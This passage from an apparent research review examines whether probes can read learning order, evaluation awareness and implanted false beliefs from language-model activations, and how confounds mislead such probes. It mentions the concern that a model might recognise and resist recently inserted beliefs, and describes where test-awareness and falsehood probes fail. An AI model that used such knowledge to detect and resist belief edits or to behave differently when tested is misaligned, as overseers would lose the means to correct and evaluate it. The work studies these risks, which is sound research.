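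The right count also depends on the stage of training. *Pretraining Data Statistics Shape the Phases of Learning Entity Comparison* (2026) analysed how models choose between two entities at successive points in pretraining. For each saved copy of a model, its regression used the number of times each entity had occurred up to that step, the true answer, and a preference for the first or last entity mentioned. It also presented every pair in both orders, so that no property of an entity could be mistaken for a preference for position. A learning-order study that compared several saved copies would likewise need to count only the occurrences each copy had trained on.

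The experimenter must also decide what to hold constant. Pretraining frequency is a confound, so adjusting for it is always appropriate. Adjusting for the model's accuracy on a fact is less straightforward, because recent training can raise accuracy, which makes it a mediator. Mehri and Schütze report the adjustments both separately and jointly, so readers can see whether an apparent effect of order disappears because of frequency or because of accuracy.

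### Whether the model uses the information

Even a probe free of confounds would show only that learning order can be read from the activations, not that the model uses this information when it answers a question. This matters for the concern that a model might recognise and resist recently inserted beliefs, because it could do so only by using information about when it learned them.

The closest evidence comes from the model's own answers. Krasheninnikov and colleagues fine-tuned their two-stage model to answer A for aliases from the first stage and B for aliases from the second, and it was right for 79.8% of held-out aliases.

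The result shows that the model's later layers can turn the signal into an answer, at least after training. But, like a probe, the model could have relied on any property that separates the two groups. The chance-level results on mixed data make an accidental difference unlikely, but familiarity remains plausible. The model may have learned to answer B for whichever aliases are more familiar to it.

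Running the same extra training on a model that had learned both datasets mixed together would give a useful baseline. If that model also scored well above 50% on held-out aliases, its answers would have to depend on something other than training order. The team does not report this comparison.

The result also doesn't show that the model used the signal before the extra training, because that training may have created the connection between the signal and the answer. Krasheninnikov and colleagues say they can't claim that models use the information in ordinary operation. They report no experiment that removes the order direction or steers along it, and no later study appears to have run one.

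Che and Li's method suggests how to run one. Let *v* be the order direction and *h* the activation for an alias from D1. The experimenter would replace the alias's position along *v* with *q*, a position taken from an alias in D2, and leave everything else unchanged:

$$h'=h+\frac{(q-v\cdot h)\,v}{\lVert v\rVert^2}$$

If the edit changed the answer of the model fine-tuned to report stages from A to B, this would show that its reports depend on the direction. Testing whether the model ordinarily uses the direction would require a task in which recency should matter. For example, the two stages could teach contradictory facts about different aliases for the same person, and the experimenter could check whether the edit changes which fact the model relies on. Edits of the same size along random directions would show whether any disturbance has the same effect.

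A related experiment suggests that the outcome could depend on the type of edit. *Detecting Outdated Knowledge in Large Language Models* (2026) studied questions about heads of government that models answered with a former office-holder. It computed a direction from the average difference between activations for outdated answers and for correct, stable ones. Removing this direction changed none of the models' answers. Adding a large multiple of it shifted the models' scores away from the outdated name, and on all five models the current holder's score rose or stayed the same. The same shift occurred on questions where the original answer was not outdated, so the paper concludes that the direction reflects competition between possible answers rather than whether an answer is outdated.

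## Matching facts on confidence, loss and activation size

Confidence is the most obvious mediator. An order probe may detect only that the model is more confident about recent facts, which would make the result much less surprising.

An experiment by Jacob Drori, in *LLMs linearly represent the accuracy of their next-token predictions*, makes this explanation plausible. A language model gives every token in its vocabulary a score, called a logit, and converts the scores into probabilities. For a token *i* with logit *z*<sub>i</sub>,

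$$\log p_i=z_i-\log\sum_j e^{z_j}$$

The loss on a token is −log *p*<sub>i</sub>, where *p*<sub>i</sub> is the probability the model gave that token, so the loss is low when the model predicted the token well. Drori used least squares to fit a linear map from Llama-3.2-1B's activations at each token to the logit the model had given that token one position earlier. The map accounted for over 60% of the variation in that logit (*R*² > 0.6) at every layer in the second half of the model except the last. Drori suggested that this might explain the learning-order result if the model has a lower loss on more recent data.

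The suggestion fits the finding that the end of the alias is one of the places where order probes work best. If fine-tuning trained the model to predict the questions as well as the answers, then after reading the first two tokens of an alias, the model would assign the third a higher probability for a recently learned alias than for an old one. The activation at the third token would reflect this difference. However, Drori did not compare early facts with late ones. Some of the 60% may also come from differences between common and rare words, which would not help a probe tell one random alias from another.

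### Activation size

A probe might also detect an activation's size, meaning its length as a vector (the square root of the sum of its squared numbers). Krasheninnikov and colleagues compared average lengths for early and late people in the two-stage model, at the 13th of its 16 layers. The test question has 15 tokens.

| Token | Early | Late | Gap in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10th | 19.23 | 19.27 | 0.16 |
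| 11th | 24.09 | 23.88 | −0.37 |
| 13th | 11.31 | 11.31 | 0.00 |
| 15th (last) | 15.43 | 16.14 | 0.64 |

At the 13th token, the averages are equal, yet the probe still reaches about 70% accuracy. This rules out the simplest explanation, that the probe labels longer activations "late", although the distributions may still differ.

At the last token, where the probe works well, late activations are clearly longer. If the lengths in both groups are roughly normal with the same spread, and the averages are *d* standard deviations apart, the best cut-off on length has an accuracy of Φ(*d*/2), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. For *d* = 0.64, that is about 62%, so length alone can't account for an accuracy of around 90%, although it may contribute. The gap also changes sign between positions, so the same cut-off rule would not work throughout the question.

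Other simple descriptions of the activations are no more helpful. Early and late people do not separate along the two directions in which last-token activations vary most, so the probe must be using a direction that accounts for little of the overall variation. Late activations do point in more varied directions than early ones, with an average cosine similarity at the last token of 0.41 between two late people, compared with 0.52 between two early people.

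### How the balancing works

Krasheninnikov and colleagues tested many such properties at once by training new probes on early and late people with matching statistics. Six statistics describe the activation: its length, its largest value, and the mean, standard deviation, skewness and kurtosis of its 2,048 numbers. Skewness measures how lopsided a distribution is, and kurtosis measures how heavy its tails are. Seven more describe the logits at the same position: their mean, standard deviation, skewness and kurtosis, the largest logit, the logarithm in the formula above, and the entropy, which is high when the model spreads its probability over many tokens.

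For each group of statistics, at each token position, the procedure was:

1. Divide the range of each statistic into *N* bins. With six statistics, this makes *N*⁶ cells, each a particular combination of bins.
2. Discard every cell that contains only early or only late people.
3. In each remaining cell, discard people at random from the larger group until the two groups are equal.
4. Train a probe on the people who are left.
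5. Train a second probe on a random sample of the same size, and a third on all the training data.
6. Test all three on the same held-out people.

The random sample is essential because a probe trained on fewer people will usually be less accurate. Only a drop in accuracy larger than the random sample's is evidence that the probe had been using the matched statistics.

Balancing the activation statistics reduced accuracy more than random removal did at only two or three of the last ten token positions. Balancing the logit statistics did so at two positions, by a larger margin. The ten positions don't offer equal chances of finding an effect, because the first comes before the alias, where no probe can beat 50%.

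The team also measured the probability the model had assigned to the preceding tokens and how uncertain it had been about them. Balancing these measures had almost no effect at most positions. This is the most direct evidence against Drori's explanation, because the probability of the token just read is closely related to the logit that Drori predicted, whereas none of the seven logit statistics depends on which token actually came next.

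To measure what the model was likely to write next, the team sampled 20 continuations of up to ten tokens from each position. They calculated how uncertain the model was over the next three, five and ten tokens, how varied the continuations were, and how long they were. Balancing these measures lowered accuracy by several percentage points at most positions. Some of the signal therefore seems to overlap with the model's confidence about what to write next, but most of it remains after balancing.

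### More cells than people

The six-statistic version uses 15 bins per statistic, which gives 15⁶ = 11,390,625 cells. The training data for the two-stage probes include at most 12,800 people, 6,400 from each stage, so there are about 890 cells for every person. Most people will be alone in their cell, and the procedure will discard them.

We can estimate how many early–late pairs would remain if each bin of a statistic held the same number of people and the statistics were unrelated. But the statistics are related. For example, the mean *m* and standard deviation *s* of an activation's values determine its length, because ‖*h*‖² = 2,048(*m*² + *s*²). The last column therefore counts no extra cells for length.

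| Bins per statistic | Cells | Pairs left if all six are unrelated | Pairs left if length adds no cells |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 15,625 | about 1,830 | about 3,960 |
| 10 | 1,000,000 | about 41 | about 385 |
| 15 | 11,390,625 | about 4 | about 53 |

More pairs than this probably survived, since the other statistics are also likely to be correlated. But the problem of small matched samples remains, and Krasheninnikov and colleagues tried as many as 75 bins per statistic. A probe with 2,048 weights learns little from 100 people, whether the sample is balanced or random. If both probes do poorly, their similar scores are weak evidence about whether the statistics matter.

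The versions with few bins are therefore the most informative. Five equal-count bins remove about 90% of a modest difference in averages between two normal distributions. At the last token, this would reduce the gap in length from 0.71 to about 0.07 and still leave thousands of people to train on. Finer bins would remove little more of the difference and discard much more data.

Sparsity is also partly why the team never matched the activation and logit statistics together. Even with only five bins per statistic, matching all 13 would create 5¹³ cells, or more than 1.2 billion. But matching the two groups separately could miss their combined effect. Suppose that a probe gets 90% accuracy from two independent cues of equal strength, one in each group. Matching either cue alone would lower its accuracy only to about 82%, and an experimenter might conclude that neither cue explained the result,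 even though the two together explained all of it.

That would still show up as an eight-point loss in each test, but at most positions the team found almost no loss from either group. Separate matching is therefore a minor weakness at those positions and a more serious one at the two where both groups had an effect.

A simpler check, which doesn't need cells, is to train a classifier to predict the stage from the 13 statistics alone. If it reached only 65% accuracy, the statistics could not fully explain the result of a probe that reached 90%. *How to remove or control confounds in predictive models* (Chyzhyk, Varoquaux and colleagues, 2022) includes this comparison among the standard ways to assess predictions from brain scans.

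### Loss on the trained answers

Krasheninnikov and colleagues write in their abstract that simple differences in "activation magnitudes, losses, or model confidence" don't seem to explain the result. The statistics listed in the 2025 version include the probabilities of earlier tokens in the test question, which reflect one kind of loss, but not the model's loss on the answers it was trained to give.

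The logits at the end of the test question reflect the model's confidence about a question it was never trained on. The model could be equally uncertain about what two aliases mean while recalling one person's birth date much better than the other's.

To match on this kind of loss, an experimenter would put each alias back into its four training questions, average the loss over the answer tokens, and balance early and late people on that average. If the model had partly forgotten most of the early answers but still knew nearly all the late ones, the groups might hardly overlap, and balancing would then leave too few people to train a probe. The later mixed training offers indirect evidence, since it presumably brought the two groups' losses much closer together and the probe still reached about 63%.

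A few summary statistics may also miss some of what the model represents about its own confidence. *Pretrained LLMs Learn Multiple Types of Uncertainty* (2025) found several distinct linear representations of uncertainty in a single model, with the most information in the intermediate layers. Order probes also work well from the middle layers onwards, so they could be reading a form of uncertainty that has little effect on the logits at that position.

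### What matching on a mediator can show

Learning order affects the model's confidence, which in turn affects its activations, so matching facts on confidence tests only whether order leaves any other trace in the activations. A drop in probe accuracy to 50% would have supported Drori's explanation without refuting the claim that activations reflect learning order.

A probe that still works after the facts are matched may depend on confidence. Suppose each fact has a score for how easy it is to learn, and the model's confidence in the fact equals that score, plus 2 if the model learned it late.

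| Ease | Confidence if early | Confidence if late |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 2 |
| 2 | 2 | 4 |
| 4 | 4 | 6 |

Matching on confidence keeps only facts with a confidence of 2 or 4. At each level, the early fact is easier than the late one. Confidence alone can no longer separate the stages, but confidence minus ease is 0 for every early fact and 2 for every late one. If the activations reflect both quantities, a linear probe can learn this difference from the matched data and score 100%, even though learning order affected only confidence in this example.

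Matching can also create a misleading cue. Before the matching, ease was unrelated to learning order. Afterwards, a probe that labelled facts "late" only when their ease was 0 would be right 75% of the time. If the experimenter had matched the test data too, that score would look like success. On unmatched test data, the same rule scores 50%. Krasheninnikov and colleagues matched only the training data, so a probe that relied on ease alone would have gained nothing.

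For a true confound, there is a good argument for the reverse. Chyzhyk and colleagues select a test set in which the confound and the target are unrelated, and train on everyone else. Accuracy on such a test set can't come from the confound alone. They applied this to predictions of fluid intelligence, the ability to solve unfamiliar problems, which correlated strongly with age (−0.67) in their sample. On ordinary test sets, the average error was 4.10 points, compared with 6.05 when they shuffled the scores. On the balanced test sets, it was 4.31, compared with 4.60 for shuffled scores, and the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.06), so the model had apparently been detecting mostly age.

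Balancing a test set by discarding examples can inflate accuracy. Snoek, Miletić and Scholte (2018), in *How to control for confounds in decoding analyses of neuroimaging data*, predicted the gender of 217 people from brain scans and tried to control for brain size by discarding people until size and gender were uncorrelated. Accuracy was higher than it should have been, and they found in simulations that this was because discarding tended to remove the people who were hardest to classify. Experimenters who balance test data for an order probe should therefore also report accuracy on the original test set.

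### Regressing a statistic out

Instead of discarding people, an experimenter can subtract the part of each activation that a statistic predicts. Let *H* be a table with one row per person and one column for each of the 2,048 numbers in the activation. Let *C* contain each person's statistics, plus a column of ones. Least squares gives the coefficients and the corrected activations:

$$\hat B=(C^{\top}C)^{-1}C^{\top}H,\qquad H'=H-C\hat B$$

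The experimenter then trains the order probe on *H*′. Every fact stays in the sample, and *C* can include all 13 statistics at once, which was not possible with balancing.

The main technical mistake is to estimate the coefficients from the training and test data together. Snoek and colleagues found that this could push accuracy significantly below chance, because it makes the features less related to the label than random data would be. Estimating the coefficients from only the training data in each round of cross-validation solved the problem in their experiments. They concluded that this was the only method they tested that controlled for confounds properly.

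Chyzhyk and colleagues are less confident in regression. They predicted the age of 9,302 people from brain scans while controlling for head movement. When they estimated the regression coefficients from the training data alone, the average error was 8.23 years, worse than the 7.12 years with shuffled ages. On test sets in which age and movement were unrelated, however, the error was 5.08 years, compared with 7.26 for shuffled ages. The scans did contain information about age beyond movement, but regression had removed too much of it.

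The same thing can happen with a mediator. Suppose that learning order shifts some number in the activation, and that within each stage this number has no relation to confidence. Because late facts have both higher confidence and a shifted activation, the regression finds a relation anyway and subtracts part of the shift. If average confidence differs by *d* standard deviations between two equally large stages, the share of the shift it removes is

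$$\frac{d^2}{d^2+4}$$

The share lost is about 9% for activation length at the last token, where *d* is 0.64, and would be 50% for a statistic with a gap of two standard deviations. An experimenter can avoid this by including the stage as another predictor when estimating the coefficients, and then subtracting only the part due to the statistic.

The formula also removes only linear relations. If an activation changes with the square of confidence, some of the effect will remain. More flexible models can capture such relations, but Chyzhyk and colleagues warn that these models may also fit chance patterns and remove signal unrelated to the confound.

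### Linear concept erasure

Regression needs the value of the statistic for every person, including those in the test set. Concept erasure instead changes the activation using only the activation itself. The best-known method comes from *LEACE* (2023), short for least-squares concept erasure. It makes the smallest possible change, on average, that leaves every number in the activation uncorrelated with the statistic. For a single statistic, let μ be the average activation, Σ the covariance matrix of the activations, and *s* the list of covariances between the activation's numbers and the statistic. If Σ is invertible, the edited activation is

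$$h'=h-\frac{s\,s^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}(h-\mu)}{s^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}s}$$

The fraction estimates how much of *h*'s deviation from the average is associated with the statistic, and the formula subtracts that part. If the statistic were the logit from Drori's experiment, a least-squares regression predicting it from the edited activations would have an *R*² of zero on the same data. Erasing all 13 statistics would remove at most 13 of the 2,048 dimensions. The experimenter would then train a new order probe on the edited activations and compare its accuracy with the original probe's.

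The guarantee covers only linear prediction, and it holds exactly only for the data used to calculate the covariances. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) shows that the amount that stays linearly predictable on new data grows with the ratio of dimensions to examples. That ratio is 0.16 with 2,048 dimensions and 12,800 people, so the experimenter should check how well a linear map can still predict the statistic for held-out people.

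Erasure also removes information about anything correlated with the statistic, including learning order. In *Preserving Task-Relevant Information Under Linear Concept Removal*, Holstege, Ravfogel and Wouters (2025) developed a version that keeps the covariance between the activations and a chosen label unchanged. This would make little difference to a probe trained afresh on the edited activations. They prove that any two such erasers that remove the same directions lead to identical predictions if the new classifier has a unique best fit and is trained without a penalty on large weights. Krasheninnikov and colleagues' probes are trained with such a penalty, so the choice of eraser could matter slightly, but the choice of directions matters much more.

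He and colleagues show why the usual choice is a poor one when the label and the erased property are related. For example, facts might be divided into high and low confidence, with 80% of late facts and 20% of early ones in the high group. LEACE makes the average activations of the two groups equal. If late facts still lie, on average, a distance *G* beyond early ones along some direction, the high group should lie further along it too, because most of its members are late. The group averages can be equal only if confidence has the opposite effect within the stages. If that effect is the same in both stages, high-confidence facts must lie about 0.94*G* closer to the early end than low-confidence facts from the same stage. So unless erasure also removes the linear signal of order, it leaves information about confidence in the activations.

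Their alternative erases the directions correlated with the property among examples that share a label. They tested it on chest X-rays, with collapsed lung as the label and the presence of a chest tube as the property to hide. It recovered most of the diagnostic accuracy that linear classifiers had lost under LEACE. For learning order, the experimenter would calculate the covariances with confidence separately among early and late facts, so that a difference in stage can't create them. If the probe still worked after this erasure, its signal would lie outside the directions correlated with confidence within a stage.

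This would be a better test than balancing, but it can't rule out the combination in the invented example, confidence minus ease. That difference doesn't vary within a stage, so within-stage erasure doesn't remove it. To test for it, the experimenter has to change confidence directly, for example by randomly giving some aliases in each stage more training examples than others. If the probe were reading the difference, the extra training would make early facts look late.

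## Changes of wording and writing style

Formatting is a pure confound because the experimenter chooses it, whereas confidence is a consequence of learning order. Asking the same test question about every person keeps the probe from reading the prompt's format, but the model may also retain information about how its training text was written. If all the early facts appeared as quiz questions and all the late ones as newspaper prose, the activation at a person's name might reflect the writing style even when the test question is identical.

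An experimenter can change the wording and check whether the probe still detects the signal, or teach contrasting facts in the same style so that the probe can't use style to tell them apart.

### A probe that read the layout

Devbunova varied the purpose and format of prompts independently and found that a probe for test awareness labelled 94.5% of rewritten everyday requests as tests. A probe can therefore respond almost entirely to a prompt's layout instead of its purpose.

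| Format | Tests | Everyday requests |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark | Questions from three standard benchmarks | User requests rewritten as benchmark questions |
| Conversational | Opening lines from a dialogue-reasoning test | User requests as people typed them |

The original probe trained on only two of these groups, the benchmark questions and the unedited user requests. The questions had a median length of 248 characters and the requests 113, so Devbunova selected requests to give the two sets nearly the same spread of lengths, with 1,076 prompts in each. The probe still went wrong, and by almost the same amount at every layer in the published results for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct.

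The probe was responding to rigid templates, such as a question followed by lettered options, and not to tone. When a language model rewrote the requests in formal academic prose but kept their structure, the probe labelled almost none of them as tests.

Text written to control for one cue can easily introduce another. In some of Devbunova's rewritten requests, the rewriting model had filled in answers, which real benchmark questions don't have. With these answers left in, the probe labelled only 55% to 70% of the multiple-choice rewrites as tests, which understated the problem. After Devbunova removed them, the figure rose to about 94%.

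A probe trained on all four groups made far fewer mistakes and recognised every conversational test prompt. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because all the everyday requests, rewritten or not, came from one collection of user chats, and the test prompts came from other datasets. The held-out prompts came from the same sources, so the probe could have learned to recognise a prompt's source instead of its purpose. Holding out a whole source would be a stricter test.

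Models can make the same mistake when they judge prompts themselves. Nayan, Sampath Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability*, asked open models whether prompts came from a test or from ordinary use. On a set of chat transcripts, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct scored an AUROC of 0.644. On Devbunova's four groups it scored 0.491, slightly worse than guessing, and the best of 32 model runs reached only 0.622.

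However, Nayan and colleagues also report that probes kept an AUROC above 0.98 on rewritten prompts, even where the models' answers fell below chance. The activations may therefore carry information about context that the models don't use. But a paraphrase can keep many of the words that distinguish the classes, and Noël could separate the classes in one of Nayan and colleagues' test sets almost perfectly by vocabulary alone.

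### Crossing learning order with style

A learning-order experiment could use the same four-group design. In each stage, the model would learn half the aliases from quiz questions and the other half from encyclopedia-style sentences. The experimenter would train a probe on early quiz aliases and late encyclopedia aliases, then test it on early encyclopedia aliases and late quiz aliases.

Suppose learning an alias late raises its score on this probe by one standard deviation, and the encyclopedia style raises it by three. On the pairing used for training, the two groups are four standard deviations apart and the accuracy is Φ(2), or 98%. On the opposite pairing, the gap is 1 − 3 = −2, and the accuracy is Φ(−1), or 16%. Accuracy that far below chance would show that the probe mainly reads style. If style had no effect, the accuracy would be the same on both pairings.

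Krasheninnikov and colleagues made the mix of wording much more varied but kept it the same in every stage, rather than teaching different stages in different styles.

### Thousands of sentence patterns

The original synthetic dataset has six sentence patterns, all of them questions. The natural-style dataset has 25 to 30 paraphrases of each, for a total of 175 templates. These include both questions and statements, such as a statement that the records show a person's birth in a certain period. Each template has 98 variants that introduce the alias in different ways, such as "the person known by the alias", which makes 17,150 patterns in total.

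The aliases are different too. The team made five-token phrases such as "prickly cyan mouse" by putting one or two adjectives before a noun, drawing from lists of 2,000 of each.

With six stages, each has about 10,700 examples. If the team chose the wording of each example at random, every template occurs about 61 times per stage, but most of the 17,150 variants occur once or not at all, so no particular sentence could identify a stage.

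Probes separated D1 from D6 with about 80% accuracy on this dataset, compared with over 90% on the synthetic one. The signal therefore doesn't depend on every alias appearing in the same few sentences.

The lower accuracy is hard to attribute to the wording, because the aliases changed at the same time and could also be responsible. With 16,000 aliases and 2,000 nouns, each noun occurs in eight aliases on average, usually spread over several stages. The model may have learned about the prickly cyan mouse in D1 and about another mouse in D6, which would make old and recent names harder to tell apart. Combining random strings like "sjdhf" with the varied templates would show how much of the drop comes from the wording.

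The test questions vary much less than the training data. There are four, none of which the model was trained on:

- What does sjdhf mean?
- What does sjdhf stand for?
- What is the name of sjdhf?
- Who is sjdhf?

Each experiment uses only one of the four prompts, so that every token stays in the same position for every alias. All four prompts ask for the identity behind the alias and end with a cue for an answer, so the experiments don't show whether a probe would still work if the alias appeared in the middle of a news article.

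### The same direction in separate runs

Comparisons between fine-tuning runs are better evidence against a formatting cue. Krasheninnikov and colleagues plotted the centroids of four runs, two on each dataset. Each run had its own random aliases and its own test question. In every run, the six centroids lay roughly on a straight line, and the four lines were roughly parallel.

The horizontal axis of this plot came from one synthetic run and one natural-style run. For each run, the team calculated the difference between the D1 and D6 centroids under each of the four test questions. They then averaged the eight differences, so the axis can't depend on the wording of a single question.

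If the later stages of one run happened to contain more statements and fewer questions, the line of centroids would follow the direction that separates statements from questions in the activations. Another run, with newly drawn aliases and wording, would have a different accidental imbalance, and its line would point elsewhere. Four such lines would be very unlikely to be parallel.

A peculiarity of one stage is also an unlikely explanation. The team found that the difference between D5 and D6 alone gives an axis that puts all six centroids in the right order. If D6 stood out only because of its style, we would not expect this axis to also put D1 to D4 in order. The axes from the differences between D1 and D2 and between D2 and D3 were less reliable, and put a few neighbouring centroids in the wrong order in several runs.

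Parallel lines don't rule out a cue that recurs in every run, such as the same kind of people always ending up in D1. They also don't rule out the general familiarity signal discussed earlier. All four runs started from the same pretrained model, so if recent training shifts aliases along a familiarity direction that model already had, the lines will be parallel regardless of wording.

The plot is also limited because it shows only two of 2,048 dimensions, and lines that look parallel there could diverge in the others. Krasheninnikov and colleagues therefore also compared probe directions in the full space. They trained one set of probes to separate D1 from D6 on the question about meaning and another set on the question about the name. The cosine similarities between the two sets were substantially different from zero across the last eight token positions.

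Two random directions in 2,048 dimensions typically have a cosine similarity of about ±0.02 (1/√2048). Unrelated probes could be more similar than that because activations vary more in some dimensions than in others. But the earlier check with random labels rules out that explanation, because it brought the similarities down to about zero.

Two directions can have a cosine similarity well above zero and still be mostly different. Noël wrapped the same tasks in six wordings that suggested a test and six that suggested ordinary use, then calculated a direction for each of the 36 pairs of wordings. Directions from the same pair but separate halves of the tasks had a cosine similarity of 0.9995, while directions from different pairs had a similarity of only 0.37.

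In four Qwen2.5 models, changing only the ordinary-use wording reversed the correlation between model size and the test-awareness score, from +0.94 to −0.82.

Noël's case was harder because the wording defined the two classes. In the learning-order experiments, early and late aliases appear in the same question, so changing the question changes the prompts for both.

We can estimate what a given similarity would mean for accuracy. Suppose that activations vary equally in all directions around the average for each class, with a normal distribution, and that the classes are *d* standard deviations apart. The best probe then has an accuracy of Φ(*d*/2). A probe from another run, whose direction has a cosine similarity *c* with the best one, has an accuracy of

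$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{c\,d}{2}\right)$$

once the experimenter has adjusted its offset. With a similarity of 0.37, an accuracy of 90% would fall to 68%. With 0.8, it would fall only to 85%. Real activations are less regular than this, so the calculation is only a rough guide. Krasheninnikov and colleagues report how similar the directions are, but not how accurate a probe from one run is on another. That would be a more direct test of transfer.

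### True and false facts in the same style

Rewording a text doesn't always separate its style from its content. A developer who inserts false beliefs with synthetic documents usually does so after all the model's other training. The false beliefs are then the most recent ones the model learned, and the only ones that came from documents of this kind. Learning order and document type are therefore both confounds for a probe meant to detect falsehood, because it could succeed by detecting either one.

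*Believe It or Not* controlled for both by teaching true facts in the same way as false ones. The researchers implanted 20 false and 20 true facts in a single copy of Llama 3.1 8B, using 40,000 synthetic documents per fact, and added 20 facts that they did not implant. Each fact had multiple-choice questions with true and false answers. The researchers trained probes on layer 15 to tell true statements from false ones, training each probe on 59 of the facts and testing it on the remaining one.

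The table shows why this discourages a probe from relying on recency or on the documents' style.

| Facts | Statement that the documents support | Result of labelling that statement false |
|---|---|---|
| 20 implanted false facts | The false one | Correct |
| 20 implanted true facts | The true one | Wrong |
| 20 facts not implanted | Neither | No help |

The researchers call these probes adversarial because they search for any shared direction that would reveal the false facts. The probes detected most of the implanted falsehoods, including blatant ones, but missed every invented event dated after the model's knowledge cutoff (the end of its pretraining data), such as the claim that an uprising against Syria's Assad regime failed in December 2024. They also missed three of the five invented events dated before the cutoff.

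*Believe It or Not* describes the missed facts as linearly indistinguishable from genuine knowledge, which goes somewhat beyond the evidence. A probe trained on 59 other facts can find only a direction that those facts share, and the experiment covered only one layer. The activations might still reveal a particular falsehood through a feature that the other facts don't share.

In another version, the researchers left out the implanted true facts, so a probe could label everything the documents supported as false and never be wrong in training. The probes became better at detecting the invented events from before the cutoff, although two of the five events still largely passed as true. They still missed all the events from after the cutoff. The improvement suggests that the documents leave some trace besides falsehood. It could be recency, machine-written style, or both, since this comparison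 doesn't separate them.

Activations clearly reveal recency for aliases, yet many recent falsehoods escaped detection, probably because the true and false statements concern the same people. For example, one invented event has the golfer Dustin Johnson turning down a move to the LIV Golf tour. His name appears both in the claim that he moved and in the claim that he refused, so recent training on the name affects both statements. Only a trace of the particular claim could separate them. When Krasheninnikov and colleagues looked for traces of particular training questions instead of names, their probes reached only about 60%.

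### The tone of the documents

Documents that teach true and false facts may differ in style even when the teaching procedure is the same. To see what an adversarial probe was detecting, the researchers trained one on all 60 facts, compared its direction with those in a sparse autoencoder's dictionary, and interpreted the 20 closest matches by hand.

Some responded to conspiracy theories or to false statements about geography and history, as one would hope in a truth probe. Others responded to hypothetical scenarios, such as a snail crawling around the moon. A third group responded to what was normal or traditional rather than surprising, and pointed towards the "true" side of the probe.

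The synthetic documents may explain this last group, because they used words for surprise much more often than ordinary web text did. When asked whether they had any surprising beliefs, the fine-tuned models often mentioned the implanted fact. The researchers suspect that the probe relied partly on this wording in the documents.

But documents about true facts came from the same procedure. If they had contained just as many expressions of surprise, those expressions would not have helped the probe. Perhaps they contained fewer, since there is more reason to call a subject unexpected in a document that claims gravity follows an inverse cube law than in one that describes a real event. The published word counts compare synthetic documents with web text, so they don't show whether the true and false documents differed in this way. A simple check would be to train a classifier to separate the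 "true" documents from the "false" ones by their words.

The comparison with the dictionary also only suggests that the probe's accuracy depends on the surprise features, since it shows just that the probe points partly in the same direction as they do. The researchers could test this dependence by removing those features' directions from the activations and measuring the accuracy again.

Experiments on learning order can avoid this problem by including true and false facts in every stage, so that any tone that comes with false claims is equally common among early and late facts. If one stage contained only implausible claims and another only plausible ones, a probe might distinguish the stages by how surprising the documents had sounded, even if the test questions were neutral.

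### Traces on unrelated text

Fine-tuning on a narrow subject can also change a model's activations on text that has nothing to do with that subject. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, ran models on 10,000 samples of general text before and after fine-tuning. At each of the first five token positions *j*, they calculated the average change in a middle layer:

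$$\bar\delta_j=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left(h^{\text{after}}_{ij}-h^{\text{before}}_{ij}\right)$$

They converted this average into words by inserting it into a short prompt and recording the model's most likely next tokens. Across 33 fine-tuned models, 20 of which had learned false facts from synthetic documents, typically 20% to 80% of the top 20 tokens were relevant to the fine-tuning subject. For a model trained on false baking advice, the top token was "Culinary". Adding a multiple of this average to that model's activations made it answer a request for a joke with a method for baking cakes.

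The researchers then gave these results to an automated investigator based on GPT-5, which could also ask the models up to five questions. It identified the general aim of the fine-tuning in 91% of cases, compared with 39% when it had 50 questions but no activation results.

A constant shift like this would not by itself help a learning-order probe. The early and late prompts go through the same finished model, so the shift adds the same amount to every score, and the probe's offset cancels it. The shift would matter if an experimenter compared activations from copies of the model saved at different times, because each copy would have its own shift.

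It could also add to the problem of stages that cover different subjects. A model that had just finished a stage on baking might predict baking as the subject of any text with slightly higher probability, and facts about baking would fit these predictions better than facts from earlier stages.

Minder and colleagues think that the shift is a form of overfitting. If every document concerns baking, the model can lower its loss by representing baking all the time. They tested this by resetting the activation along the direction of the shift to its value before fine-tuning, and leaving everything else alone:

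$$\tilde h=h^{\text{after}}+\frac{\bar\delta\cdot(h^{\text{before}}-h^{\text{after}})}{\lVert\bar\delta\rVert^2}\,\bar\delta$$

This made all three models the researchers tested worse at predicting the fine-tuning documents. It made two of them better at predicting ordinary text, as the overfitting explanation implies. The third, Gemma 3 1B, got slightly worse on ordinary text, but resetting other directions made it worse by about the same amount.

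### Mixing in unrelated text

If the traces come from overfitting to a single subject, more varied training data should weaken them. Minder and colleagues mixed 40,000 synthetic documents about a false fact with 4,000 to 80,000 samples of ordinary web text. Even the smallest addition substantially reduced the traces. With equal amounts of both, the automated investigator could identify no more than the broad subject on average. With twice as much web text, adding the shift to the activations hardly made the models' writing more like the fine-tuning documents, although some relevant tokens remained in Qwen3 1.7B.

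The effect was largest in Llama 3.2 1B, the model that Krasheninnikov and colleagues used for most of their experiments. Its traces fell to the baseline with only 4,000 samples of web text. But it also learned the false facts less well, and this decline was greater than in the other two models.

The adversarial probes described above were tested on a model fine-tuned without such mixing. To save computation, *Believe It or Not* left out web text when implanting the 40 facts, although its main experiments used equal amounts of web text and synthetic documents. The 40-fact model may therefore have had stronger traces of fine-tuning than a more careful edit would leave.

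The same treatment would be a useful control for learning order. An experimenter could add the same amount of web text to every stage and check whether probes still separated D1 from D6. The comparison would be fair only if the model learned the facts equally well with and without the web text. Otherwise, lower probe accuracy could just mean that the model had learned less about the aliases. Longer training could make up the difference, but it would also increase the number of exposures, so the experimenter would need to extend every stage equally.

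Such a test would also help show whether the result applies beyond narrow fine-tuning. Minder and colleagues found little or no trace after the broad training that turns a base model into a chat assistant, and weaker traces in models adapted to a wider field. The experiments on aliases used thousands of short facts in one narrow domain. A developer's ordinary update, which mixes many subjects and formats, might leave a much fainter trace of when the model learned each fact.
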